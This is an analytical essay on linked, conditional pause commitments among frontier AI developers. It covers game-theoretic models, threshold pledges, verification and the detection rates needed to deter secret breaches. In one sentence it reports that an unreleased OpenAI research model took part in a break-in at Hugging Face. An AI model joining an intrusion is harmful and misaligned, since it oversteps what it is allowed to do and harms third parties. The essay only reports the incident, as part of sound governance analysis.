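# Linking AI Commitments Between Parties That Cannot Observe Each Other

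## Why each party waits for the others

A linked commitment is a promise whose force depends on what another party promises or does. Rival AI developers, and rival states, often say they would slow down if the others did too. But none of them can see what the others train, deploy or run internally, so none can easily tell whether the others have slowed down and it must now do the same.

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, made one such promise on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing work on the most capable models, and it offered to help build systems that would let developers check that others had stopped. If such systems existed, the company wrote, "we expect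 that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### A pause by one developer alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to pause training if its models outran its safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic explains that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. In June, Anthropic added that a developer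 could pause alone immediately, but that doing so would mostly change which developer leads.

It is less clear how quickly a developer that pauses alone would lose its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the gap between US companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But followers rely partly on the leader's work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind that draws 81% of its initial progress from what the leader has already worked out. As the gap closes, the follower has less to draw on, so it needs twelve months rather than six to catch a leader that has halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories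 are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the US. It concludes that the US could slow down somewhat without an agreement and probably keep its lead.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, and they are too favourable to the leader when the rival is strong. If the follower has as much compute (chips, data centres and electricity) as the leader, Gan's twelve months shrink to 4.4. A company with a well-equipped competitor a few months behind it has very little room to pause, and pausing does not stop that competitor from advancing the frontier.

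### Two games

Whether a joint pause can hold depends on what each side would do if it were certain the other had stopped. In the table below, two developers, A and B, can each restrain themselves or race. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

The first case is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
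| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. Trust doesn't help, because the surer A is that B will comply, the more A expects to gain by breaking the deal.

The assurance game differs in one payoff. A party that races while the other restrains now gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because an unsafe model would hurt its own developer as well:

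| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains, earning 3 instead of 2, but still does better by racing if B races. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both restrain or both race, and A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If A puts that probability at *c*, restraint earns it 3*c* on average and racing earns it 2*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + *c*. Restraint is better when *c* is above one half. If restraining alone earned A less, for example −2 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to three quarters.

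In the assurance game, A will want to comply once it has convincing evidence that B complies, without any fine or threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, compliance requires detection and a penalty. The gain from secret breach, *g*, is 5 − 3 = 2 in the first table. Suppose B discovers a breach with probability *p* and returns to racing early enough to leave A with 1 instead of 5. Cheating then brings A 5 − 4*p* on average, which is no better than complying once *p* reaches one half. At *p* = 3/4 it brings only 2, the cheater's payoff in the second table, so detection with a credible response can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

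Gan finds something similar in his model of two countries. Both gain from joint restraint, but each would still like to advance secretly. Monitoring can deter this if it costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however, so even a well-monitored agreement fails if neither country expects the other to join.

Much depends on how early the other parties detect a defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that enforce agreed rules, argues that verification stabilises an agreement by making it hard for a defector to build a large lead. The exception is a decisive move that a defector could complete before anyone reacts. With near-real-time checks, the defector would have to complete such a move within perhaps hours.

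Which game the developers are in depends on whether each would go on racing if it knew that the others had stopped. The usual answer is the first game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows together, while any laboratory that slows alone risks defeat, but that is true of both tables. Anthropic's essay contains evidence for both games. A company that expects to pause once its rivals verifiably pause has the preferences of the assurance game. Yet Anthropic also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, and that payoff is the 5 in the first table.

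Which table fits the industry may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The paper compares racing with pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without necessarily halting. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, and only pacing is at high risk. In a middle range both are, much as in the assurance game. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about losses to the public. Two people who disagree about which table fits the industry may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the next models are.

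### What rivals cannot see

The firms in that basic model watch each other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let capabilities stay secret until deployment, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival was able to respond. Between real rivals at least four activities are hard to see:

- Training runs: the chips and power that feed them also serve ordinary computing, so a forbidden run can look from outside like permitted work.
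- Internal deployment: a company can put a model to work on its own code and research without releasing it, which leaves rivals no product to test.
- Algorithmic research: a better training method may exist only as an idea and some code, and it lets a developer get more out of the same chips.
- Military use: states keep it secret on purpose, and the companies that work for them usually may not talk about it.

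Training runs are probably the least hidden of these. *Against racing to AGI* argues that frontier models may continue to need physically large clusters of chips, which are relatively easy to monitor, though gains in algorithmic efficiency could make this monitoring less effective.

Internal deployment gives outsiders nothing comparable. In July 2026 the public learned of an unreleased OpenAI research model only because the model had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then described the model as an internal prototype it had never meant to release. On military use, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency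 for offensive cyber operations. A foreign government weighing Anthropic's offer of restraint would want to know about such work but could not ask to inspect it.

Even a simple delay is hard to confirm. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its stock prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

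Detecting a breach is different from verifying compliance. An intelligence service may detect a breach by photographing an undeclared data centre, but if it finds nothing, the rival may be complying or the service may have looked in the wrong place. Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is complying, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as a central means of building trust in treaties. Finding no breach supports that confidence only if the search would probably have detected one.

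Suppose that A initially thinks B is as likely to cheat as to comply, and that there are no false alarms. If a breach has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, a period without alarms raises A's confidence that B is complying from 50% to about 56%. If the chance is 90%, the same period raises it to about 91%. A party that needs 75% confidence before it stops would be satisfied only in the second case. Anthropic calls detectability the lower of the two standards and considers even this standard much harder to meet for AI than for other technologies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, sets the higher standard, under which parties should have assurance that nobody else is running a secret project.

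### The four parts of a linked commitment

A linked commitment has four parts. The condition is what must be true of the other parties for the promise to bind. The compliance signal is the evidence, always imperfect, that a party uses to judge whether the condition holds. The response is what a party may or must do when the signal indicates a breach. A binding device is anything that penalizes breaking the promise or makes it impossible, such as a law, a bond or a hardware lock.

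Anthropic's June 2026 statement comes closest to giving a complete condition. It requires that well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, have verifiably slowed or stopped. The statement doesn't name these developers, and Goldstein points out that the word "China" never appears in the analysis. Anthropic also didn't say how much slowing would count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example of a more measurable condition, a cap on the size of new training runs, which states could set loosely for a slowdown or tightly for a full stop.

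No party can yet tell whether the others are complying, because the promise depends on verification systems that nobody has built. Anthropic committed to researching such systems, and cited the INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can build them if they have decades to do so.

Anthropic described what it would do if the others stopped, but not how it would respond if one of them then resumed, such as whether it would warn them, wait or restart at once. It also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but left all three open.

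Anthropic's statement is not binding either. "We expect that we would" is a forecast of its own behaviour, and the company would break no contract if it changed its mind. It had withdrawn a firmer pledge four months earlier.

Critics objected to this looseness. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, suspected that the June statement was publicity for a stock listing and that it described an option "they don't actually plan to take". Anthropic had confidentially filed for the listing that same week, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). Tech Trenches called the statement a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of the rivals will always refuse. This objection has force even if Anthropic was sincere. If every frontier developer published the same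 statement, they could all keep racing without breaking their word.

### The employees' letter and the three-step plan

Seven weeks later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the competing companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing technical and governance tools for pacing. They observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. One version had 1,171 signatures, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Signing did not oblige anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

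Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects parts of this to need government support, and antitrust law is one obstacle.
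3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking regardless of what its rivals did. That step could supply part of the compliance signal missing from the June statement. The second and third steps depend on other parties, and the outline does not settle what Anthropic would do if one of those parties cheated.

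By late November the evaluators had begun work, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This seems hard to reconcile with the June statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the remark to be about a pause without China, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If Amodei clearly said yes, that would suggest the preferences of the assurance game, in which good verification might be enough. If he said no, Anthropic would not stop completely even if it knew exactly what its rivals were doing, though it might still agree to a slower pace.

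## How a promise that depends on other promises takes effect

Even if every frontier developer wanted a joint pause, each might refuse to stop first. A developer can make an unconditional promise to pause whatever the others do, or a conditional promise to pause only if the others commit to the same thing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example of a conditional promise, in which a driver in busy traffic may make room for another driver only if that driver commits to moving along and not staying in the lane.

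### Unconditional and conditional promises

Suppose A makes a binding, unconditional promise to restrain itself in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. B can now count on A's restraint, so it earns 3 by restraining itself and 5 by racing. B races, and A gets 0. If A had promised nothing and raced too, it would have earned 1.

A could instead file a pledge to restrain itself if B files the same pledge, and to race otherwise. Filing here means depositing a text that B can read and A can no longer change. This gives each developer a third option:

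| | B restrains regardless | B races regardless | B files the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restrains regardless | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A races regardless | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A files the pledge | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If A has filed a pledge, B gets 0 by restraining itself regardless of what A does, 1 by racing and 3 by filing a pledge too, so B files. Whatever B chooses, A earns at least as much by filing as by either other option. But both developers racing regardless is still an equilibrium, because A gains nothing by filing if B races anyway.

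### Why waiting for action fails

The pledge in the table depends on what the other party has filed. Many promises depend instead on what the other party does, and these can be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) considers two players in a prisoner's dilemma who each promise to match the other's move. Both promises are kept if both players cooperate or if both defect. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises. Two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50 have the same problem, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

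Developers who promise to match each other will probably keep racing, because they are already racing. Each looks for evidence that another has stopped, finds none, and continues without breaking its promise.

Two parties can avoid each waiting for the other to pause first by making each promise depend on the other party's commitment to pause. Once both promises are on file, both conditions are met, even though neither party has paused yet, and the promises take effect together. Ordinary contracts work this way, as do treaties that enter into force after a set number of ratifications.

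### An example with five developers

Suppose five developers each say how many of the other four must pause before they will:

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others required | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If each party waits for others to act, nobody pauses. Even A and B, which have the lowest numbers, need to see two others pause first. If D and E paused anyway, A and B would follow and then C, but neither D nor E is willing to do that.

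If they file these numbers as pledges with a registry that activates them together, all five pause. Each then has four others pausing with it, which is enough even for E.

Promises take effect for the largest group of developers in which every member's condition holds. To find that group, the registry starts with everyone who has filed, removes any developer that requires more others than remain, and repeats this until no more removals are needed. There is only one largest group as long as every condition has the form "at least this many others". If every member's condition holds in each of two groups, all the conditions also hold when the groups are combined, because adding members cannot break such a condition.

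Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, writes the rule as a formula. Let *mᵢ* be the number of others that party *i* requires. In a group of *k*, each member has *k* − 1 others with it, so party *i* is satisfied if *mᵢ* < *k*. The size of the activated group is

*K* = the largest *k* for which at least *k* parties have *mᵢ* < *k*.

All five numbers in the example are below 5, so *K* is 5.

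Now suppose E withdraws. The remaining four can still pause, because C and D need three others and have them. But if D also raises its number from 3 to 4, the pledges unravel:

| Developers remaining | Who leaves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D | requires four others, has three |
| A, B, C | C | requires three others, has two |
| A, B | A and B | each requires two others, has one |

Nobody pauses, although A, B and C never changed their conditions. The original group is fragile too, since E is the only member it can lose without collapsing. If A left, E would have only three others and would leave. C and D would then have only two others each and would also leave, and B would end up alone.

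### Program equilibrium and the commitment folk theorem

Game theorists have worked out how much such pledges could achieve under ideal conditions. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1, the payoff for mutual defection in the table above, instead of 3. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium without needing future rounds in which the players could punish each other. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

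Tennenholtz also proves that, in games with any number of players, programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, whether or not they randomize. The only condition is that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The theorem assumes that every program can read the others completely, that each program reaches a decision, and that the players carry it out. A published pledge is easy to read, but readers can't tell from its text whether the company will act on it. Comparing texts is also a crude way to check whether two pledges match. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle, since two pledges with the same meaning but different punctuation would not count as identical.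 They study programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so two programs that act alike get the same response.

Kalai and his co-authors use a broader idea, the commitment device, which is anything that selects a player's action in response to the other player's device. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, and flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If the spouses' payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, and two flexible lawyers cooperate.

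The commitment folk theorem applies to any two-player game with finitely many strategies. In such a game, some set of commitment devices can sustain every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it can guarantee itself. The devices are voluntary, so either player can decline to commit and play the original game.

The theorem also covers outcomes that independent choices cannot produce. Suppose two rivals get 2 each if both fight over a prize. If only one gives way, that one gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both give way, they get nothing. When each rival randomises separately, the best equal outcome is an average of 3⅛ each. With a shared lottery over who gives way, they average 5 each. To run the lottery without a mediator, each seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, and one rival gives way if the numbers match and the other if they differ. A rival who picks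 at random has an even chance of getting the prize, whatever number the other picks.

Kalai and colleagues assume that each device responds correctly to the other, and they leave partly observable devices to future work. They also note that having so many equilibria makes it hard to settle on one. A buyer and a seller choosing among many possible contracts have a deal only if both sign the same one, so they will probably need to talk first. Neither theorem covers private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* tries to fill that gap with devices that reveal a player's information only if certain conditions hold. A developer might use something similar if its threshold depended on secrets about its own models.

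### Assurance contracts and common commitments

People use a simple threshold pledge, the assurance contract, to pay for shared projects. Suppose a project costs $100 and is worth $15 to each of ten people. Each pledges $10, and the organiser returns the money if the total falls short, so pledging is safe. Anyone who holds back gives up a net gain of $5, because the project fails without them. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) showed that a mechanism like this can fund worthwhile projects efficiently when the participants know what the project is worth to one another.

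People may still not bother to pledge if they expect the project to fail. Tabarrok (1998) proposed a "dominant assurance contract", which pays a bonus to those who pledged if the project fails. With a $1 bonus, each of the ten people gains $5 by pledging if the other nine pledge and $1 otherwise, so pledging is the best choice whatever the others do. A sponsor could make the same offer to AI developers, though it might attract some that expect the pause to fail and only want the bonus.

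*Price carbon — I will if you will* (MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2015) applies conditional promises to climate policy. It proposes that countries negotiate a common carbon price that each would accept if the others did. A country that agrees to a higher price gets a higher price from everyone else in return. Suppose three countries offer $40, $30 and $20 and the lowest offer binds them all. The country offering $20 cannot lower its offer without also lowering the price the others pay. The weakness is that one reluctant country sets the price for everyone, whereas the rule in the five-developer example would leave that country out.

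Developers could also slow down gradually. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, a preliminary paper by Oechssler (2026), proposes that each party file two conditional statements per round, one that protects the current arrangement and one that offers more. For example, five developers that have each slowed by 10% could file both "10% if the others do 10%" and "30% if the others do 30%". If one refuses the higher figure, they all stay at 10%. If they all accept it, they can move to 30%, in that round or a later one. Oechssler proves that repeated rounds lead to an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. The proof assumes that players look mainly at the last round and avoid offers that could leave them worse off than they are now.

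### Experiments with conditional pledges

Reischmann tested the activation rule on 195 participants in Heidelberg, mostly students, who played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player had 10 points and could keep them or put them into a common project. Each contribution gave every member of the group 6 points. Contributing therefore left a player 4 points worse off whatever the others did, but if everyone contributed, each player earned 30 points, compared with 10 if no one did.

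Some groups could only contribute or not contribute. In the others, players stated how many other contributors they required, and a computer activated the largest satisfied group. This second design is the binary conditional contribution mechanism. In a further version of both games, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and only that player knew it. The table gives the average contribution rates over the last ten rounds, counting only the players who could benefit:

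| | Ordinary contributions | Conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 60% | 93% |
| Some may not benefit | 53% | 81% |

Contribution rates were similar in the early rounds, then declined under ordinary contributions but not under conditional pledges. When everyone benefited, every group using pledges had four or five contributors in each of the last four rounds. When some players might not benefit, contributions fell sharply at the end, because some players tried to free-ride and a single defection could reduce the whole group's contributions to zero.

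*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) presents both the theory and the experiment, with thresholds that count all contributors, including the player making the pledge. It proves that all stable outcomes are efficient if players keep choosing improvements and avoid risky messages. In the 2015 version, about half of the messages or fewer met both requirements, but 14 of the 20 groups using pledges settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. The theory therefore predicted the groups' final outcomes better than it predicted how they reached them.

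An efficient outcome can still include a free rider. If four players each promise to contribute only if three others do, those four earn 24 points each, while the fifth keeps its own 10 and earns 34. The students could tolerate this because the fifth player did them no harm. An AI developer that kept training while four rivals paused could take the lead, so the four might refuse to pause unless it paused too.

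The mechanism has also worked outside small laboratory groups. Oechssler cites an experiment with groups of 15 and a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000. In the fundraiser, people promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised as much.

Larger groups may have trouble setting up an enforcement scheme. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let participants create institutions that could impose sanctions or enforce commitments to cooperate. These almost never formed when groups had eight or twelve people instead of four. A larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees, and Detemple and Kosfeld note that this is a particular obstacle when the rules require unanimity. This is a reason to start with a few frontier developers and to avoid giving each one a veto.

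### Two real threshold pledges

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a threshold pledge between US states. Each member passes a law giving its votes in the Electoral College, which formally elects the president, to the winner of the national popular vote. These laws take effect only when the members together hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes. Until then, each member keeps its current system, so no state has to switch alone.

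Virginia joined the compact in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). The compact now has 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, and needs 48 more, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. In late November, when the total was still 222, NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) identified five more states, with 61 votes in total, that might join after Democratic victories in the midterm elections. Based on the state totals in Blaze Media's *Electoral College coming to an end*, the compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and at least two of Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada to reach 48. They would have to join by 20 July 2028 for the compact to govern that year's election.

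All five are battleground states, and they would lose much of their influence under a national popular vote. NPR reports that some Democrats have become more reticent, and that Arizona's governor, who used to support the compact, has not commented recently. This may be because a state gives up little by joining while the total is far below 270, but the state that takes it past 270 changes how the country elects its president. Similarly, AI developers might readily sign a pause pledge until their signature would activate it.

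The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact takes effect based on how many electoral votes its members hold, not how many states join, and a pause pledge could similarly count computing power instead of companies. The compact's threshold is easier to check, since anyone can look up which states have passed the law. But members would have to rely on vote counts run by other states under different rules. Norman Miller, a law professor quoted by NPR, would want uniform rules and a federal authority to count the votes. Legal scholars also question whether the states need the consent of Congress.

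Under a 2026 proposal, individual AI researchers would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers at the frontier companies pledged the same. Participants could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company, without naming the companies. The companies on the provisional list were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

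Unlike the employees' letter described in the previous section, which committed its signatories to nothing, this pledge could cost people their jobs. Researchers on US work visas might have only 60 days to find a new sponsor, and those in China might face consequences beyond losing their jobs. The proposal did not specify the number of signatures or the length of the walkout, and its author was looking for someone else to run it. It also had no risk-free way to confirm that a signatory worked at a given company. One reader estimated that the developers they trusted least were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need staff from xAI to join.

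### Where the logic breaks

Some conditions are incompatible even when every party is sincere. A leading developer might agree to pause only while it is six months ahead, and its nearest rival only once it is less than three months behind, so no joint pause satisfies both. Conditions that exclude a particular rival may also produce two groups of parties, either of which could have its promises take effect, but not both at once. The registry then needs a further rule for choosing between them.

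Parties may also inflate their thresholds. Suppose A, B, C and D would pause under the original numbers of 2, 2, 3 and 3, but each files a 4 to put pressure on E. If E joins, all five pause. If E refuses, nobody pauses, and the other four lose a four-party pause that all of them would have accepted. Bluffing can still make sense. In Reischmann's game, if four players each require four others, the fifth gets 30 points for joining and 10 for refusing, instead of the 34 it could get by free-riding. A developer that doesn't want a pause can also file a number it expects the group never to reach, then take credit for being willing.

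Finally, a pledge may take effect without being kept. In the experiments a computer took the points, and in an assurance contract the organiser can hold the money in advance, but a pause depends on what each company does inside its own data centres. If A and B file matching pledges and B secretly goes on training, A gets 0 and B gets 5, as if A had promised to restrain itself unconditionally. The parties could agree that a pledge lapses once its condition stops holding, so that A can resume training when it discovers the breach. With the five developers' original numbers, however, discovering a breach by A, B, C or D would release all the others and end the pause, as would a false alarm.

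## How reliable detection has to be

Whether a pause holds depends on two probabilities. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that a breach sets off an alarm within a given period. The false alarm rate, *q*, is the chance that a complying party sets one off in the same period. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cheating stopped being advantageous once *p* reached one half. That calculation left out false alarms and the possibility that a developer who breaks a pause also loses cooperation in every later period.

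### The detection condition

Suppose A and B have paused, and each period of cooperation is worth *c* to A. A secret breach adds *g* to A's payoff in that period. A's discount factor is *d*, so a payoff of 1 next period is worth *d* today. An alarm ends the deal for good, and both sides then race and get 0.

If A complies, it gets *c* now, and the deal survives into the next period with probability 1 − *q*. The value of complying, *V*, is therefore equal to *c* + *d*(1 − *q*)*V*, which gives

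*V* = *c* / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

If A breaches the deal once, it gains *g* but lowers the deal's chance of survival from 1 − *q* to 1 − *p*. Survival is worth *dV* to A, so complying pays when

*d*(*p* − *q*)*V* ≥ *g*.

If *c* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 3, a breach brings in three times as much as one period of cooperation. With no false alarms, *V* is 10, the left side is 9*p*, and *p* must be at least 0.33. A false alarm rate of 5% lowers *V* to 6.9 and raises the minimum *p* to 0.53.

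False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. They end the deal sooner, after an average of 20 periods at a 5% rate, so A has less to lose by cheating. A may also lose the deal even if it complies. With these numbers the condition simplifies to *p* ≥ ⅓ + 4*q*, so for each extra percentage point of false alarms, the detection rate must rise by four points. If the false-alarm rate *q* is above about 17%, even certain detection does not deter A.

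The table gives the lowest detection probability that deters a breach, for *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.9:

| False alarm rate | *g* = 1 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 1% | 13% | 37% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% | 53% | impossible |
| 10% | 31% | 73% | impossible |

These figures count only alarms about A. If false alarms about B, at the same 5% rate, also end the deal, the required detection probability for *g* = 3 rises from 53% to 71%. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) gives this two-sided condition in other symbols and calculates how much false alarms reduce the players' earnings. In its setting, where each signal is wrong 10% of the time and *d* is 0.9, two players who both comply but stop for good at the first bad signal earn only 37% of what they would earn from uninterrupted cooperation.

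Both *p* and *q* depend on the length of the period. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. The error rate for a single test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the parties will run it.

The discount factor, *d*, matters as much as the alarm. A developer may care little about later periods because it is impatient, or because it expects an outside company to overtake everyone and make the deal worthless. With *c* = 1 and *g* = 3, *d* has to be at least 0.75 for the deal to be worth keeping, even with a perfect alarm.

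### Detection before the prize is won

Now let *g* be 12. Even with certain detection and no false alarms, A loses only the rest of the deal by breaching, which is worth 9, and so comes out ahead by 3. More accurate detection cannot help, because A already has the gain when the penalty comes, so the breach has to be detected before the gain is secure.

Suppose instead that A needs four periods of secret work to win the 12, and that an alarm in any of the first three periods lets the others respond in time to deny A the prize. Let the alarm have only a 20% chance of going off in each period, with no false alarms. Each further period is then worth *s* = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 as much to A as the one before, allowing for both discounting and the risk of detection. The breach is worth

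1 + *s* + *s*² + 13*s*³ + 10*s*⁴ ≈ 9.8,

where 13 is the prize plus the fourth period's cooperation, and 10 is the value of going back to compliance afterwards. Complying from the start is worth 10. A weak alarm that sounds during the work can therefore deter a breach that a perfect alarm afterwards could not.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) similarly describes an inspector's aims as deterring illegal activity and, if that fails, detecting it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. Some inspection models leave out timing. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) points out that if the parties do not care when things happen, the overall chances of a false alarm and of a missed violation are enough to work out the best test. Rival developers do care about timing. A check on chips or electricity during a training run might catch a breach early enough, but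 a test of the finished model probably would not.

### Combining several checks

No single check has to meet the condition alone. Suppose the parties have three independent checks, each with a 50% chance of detecting a breach and a 5% false alarm rate. With *c* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 3, the left side of the condition has to reach 3. Whether it does depends on how many alarms the parties require before they act:

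| Rule | Breach detected | False alarm | *d*(*p* − *q*)*V* | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 50% | 5% | 2.79 | No |
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 14.3% | 2.89 | No |
| At least two of three | 50% | 0.7% | 4.16 | Yes |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% | 1.12 | No |

Acting on any single alarm catches most breaches, but it also makes the deal so likely to collapse over a false alarm that A has little reason to protect it. Requiring two alarms catches no more breaches than one check would, but it works because it almost eliminates false alarms.

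This depends on the checks making their mistakes independently. If all three always give the same result, they amount to one check, and the left side is 2.79 under every rule. Partial correlation lowers it less. If a common cause makes the checks agree half the time and they are independent the other half, the two-of-three rule has a false alarm rate of 2.9% and the left side is still about 3.4. It falls below 3 only when the common cause operates about 80% of the time.

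Correlated misses are more dangerous, because a party that plans to cheat can create them. If two of the three checks rely on the same power meter and A tampers with it, only the third can still raise an alarm, so the two-of-three rule never detects anything. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal what it has done. An error rate measured on cooperative sites may therefore be far too low for a site whose owner is trying to hide something.

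### Suspending the deal instead of ending it

Ending a deal permanently after one alarm is wasteful if the alarm was false. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information*, studied a less drastic response in a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it may be low either because a member has overproduced or because demand is weak. When the price falls below a set level, the members fight a price war for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

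In this equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The members know that nobody cheated, but they fight the war anyway because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences.

A pause could work the same way, with an alarm suspending the deal for *T* periods. The value of complying becomes

*V* = *c* / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*) − *qd*^(*T*+1)),

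and complying pays when *d*(*p* − *q*)(1 − *d*^*T*)*V* ≥ *g*. Take a good check, with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05, and keep *g* at 3. Ending the deal for good gives a left side of 5.3, which is more deterrence than the parties need. A suspension of seven periods gives 3.2 and raises the value of the deal from 6.9 to 8.1. Six periods would give 2.96, slightly too little. The best suspension is the shortest one that still deters a breach, and a weak check may leave no room for one. If *p* were only 0.53, even a permanent end would barely be enough.

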